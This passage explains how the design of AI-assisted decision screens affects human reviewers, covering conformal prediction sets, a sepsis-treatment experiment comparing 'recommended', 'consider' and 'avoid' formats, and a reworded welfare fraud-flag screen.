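A screen can list every plausible answer instead of showing one label. *Conformal prediction* builds such lists, called prediction sets, so that they contain the right answer at a chosen average rate, such as 95%.

A simple version needs past cases whose answers are known and that the model didn't train on. For each one, the designer takes the probability the model gave to the true answer and subtracts it from 1. A large result means that the model found the truth surprising. With 99 past cases and a target of 95%, the designer sorts the results from smallest to largest and uses the 95th as the threshold. For a new case, the set includes every answer for which

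1 − *p* ≤ threshold,

where *p* is the model's probability for that answer. The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same mix of cases as the past ones.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.10 to be shown. For one claim, the model gives 0.50 to "no problem", 0.30 to "claimant's error", 0.14 to "fraud" and 0.06 to "agency's error". The caseworker sees the first three. Unlike the label "possible fraud", this set at least shows innocent explanations.

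Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, doubt that such sets have a clear use for decision-makers. A set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. A caseworker who divides the probability equally among the three answers will put the chance of fraud at 33%, although the model's estimate was 14%. Someone who plans for the worst possibility in the set may investigate every claim whose set includes fraud. Another caseworker may use the set only to check whether it includes their own answer.

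The 95% can also mislead because it is an average over many claims and doesn't apply to each one. Among 2,000 claims, for example, the sets could contain the right answer for 1,843 of 1,900 ordinary claims but only 57 of 100 claims from people who recently arrived in the country. The overall rate would be 95%, but the sets for the newcomers would be wrong 43% of the time.

These objections come from decision theory rather than an experiment, and Hullman and colleagues accept that sets may still help in practice. They cite research in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. Requiring this would be risky where the reviewer has information the model lacks. In the invented claim, a caseworker who discovers that the agency itself had recorded an address wrongly would not find the right answer in the set.

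### Recommending, suggesting or ruling out

A designer can also keep the model's output and change what the reviewer has to do with it. In theory, a list of options should leave more room for independent judgement than a single recommendation. Several of the researchers who studied how doctors reason about sepsis later tested this in an experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians between October and December 2025. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

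Each physician chose treatments for up to six difficult cases. The AI system used the estimated risk of death to rank 12 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians saw its best choice as a "Recommended Treatment", its best two or three as "Options to Consider", or its worst one to three as "Options to Avoid". For one randomly chosen case, they saw no advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

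| What physicians saw | Best treatments chosen | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did better when shown a recommended treatment than when shown options to avoid, and this was the only reliable difference between the three formats. None of the formats was reliably better than no advice, although the recommended treatment came close.

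The researchers had chosen a type of case that the system handles poorly, so physicians who followed every recommendation would have done badly. Many instead adjusted the recommendation. When it was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug with a different amount of fluid, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice. That increase could be due to chance, but when the recommendation was good, physicians chose neighbouring treatments much less often than those without advice (21.3% against 48.7%). They seem to have distinguished good advice from poor advice to some extent. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

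The lists didn't have this effect. Physicians were drawn to options on the "consider" list about as much when those options were poor as when they were good. When the "avoid" list included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without advice. In written comments, 23 participants said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

This appears to conflict with the crisis-hotline experiment, in which the model's bias affected people's decisions when the output was an instruction but not when it was a flag. However, the two experiments offered different choices. A doctor can give slightly less fluid than the system recommends, but a hotline worker choosing between the police and medical help had no option close to the recommended one. A caseworker has such an option if the agency allows a phone call or a request for a single document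 before a full investigation.

The three formats differed not only in wording but also in which treatments they showed and how many, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "recommended". Still, it gives a reason not to assume that softer or less direct wording will make reviewers more independent.

### A "possible fraud" screen, rewritten

Suppose the agency that gave a claimant a score of 0.62 has checked its flags and found that 14% are right, as in the worked example. It could then replace "possible fraud" with the wording below.

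| Part of the screen | Wording | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Please check the address history" | Not tested against "possible fraud" |
| Observed facts | "Four addresses on file. One earlier claim. Assets just under the limit. The model has already counted these facts." | Partly tested: lists of detected features, with emails and birds. The last sentence is untested |
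| How often such flags are right | "Of every 100 claims that this model flags, about 14 are fraudulent and 86 are not." | Partly tested: numbers beside risk labels, with former jurors |
| What would clear the claimant | "An ordinary reason for the moves, such as a short tenancy or leaving a violent partner. Statements that confirm the assets." | Not tested |

The evidence for listing the facts comes mainly from the email experiment, in which concepts helped people reject wrong labels. The screen shows the facts without interpreting them, because a persuasive explanation of why they look suspicious could make a wrong flag more convincing. Telling the caseworker that the model has already used the facts is meant to keep the caseworker from counting them twice.

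In Batastini's study, former jurors estimated the risk much more accurately after hearing a probability, but the probability didn't change the sentence they favoured. Similarly, a caseworker might know that only 14 in 100 flags are right and still treat every flagged claimant with suspicion. That figure is also an average, so an agency with enough past cases should give the rate for claims with similar scores.

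The final part of the screen is the most speculative. It gives the caseworker an innocent explanation to look for as well as a guilty one, which might make the search less one-sided. But a caseworker could treat the examples as a complete list and reject a claimant whose honest reason isn't on it. Asking for proof could also hurt people who left home without their papers.

The wording also has to fit the action that follows. When 14 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, a check is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a fraud is more than about six times the harm of checking an honest person (86/14). A short phone call could easily meet that standard, but stopping someone's payments for a month might not, however carefully the agency words the screen.
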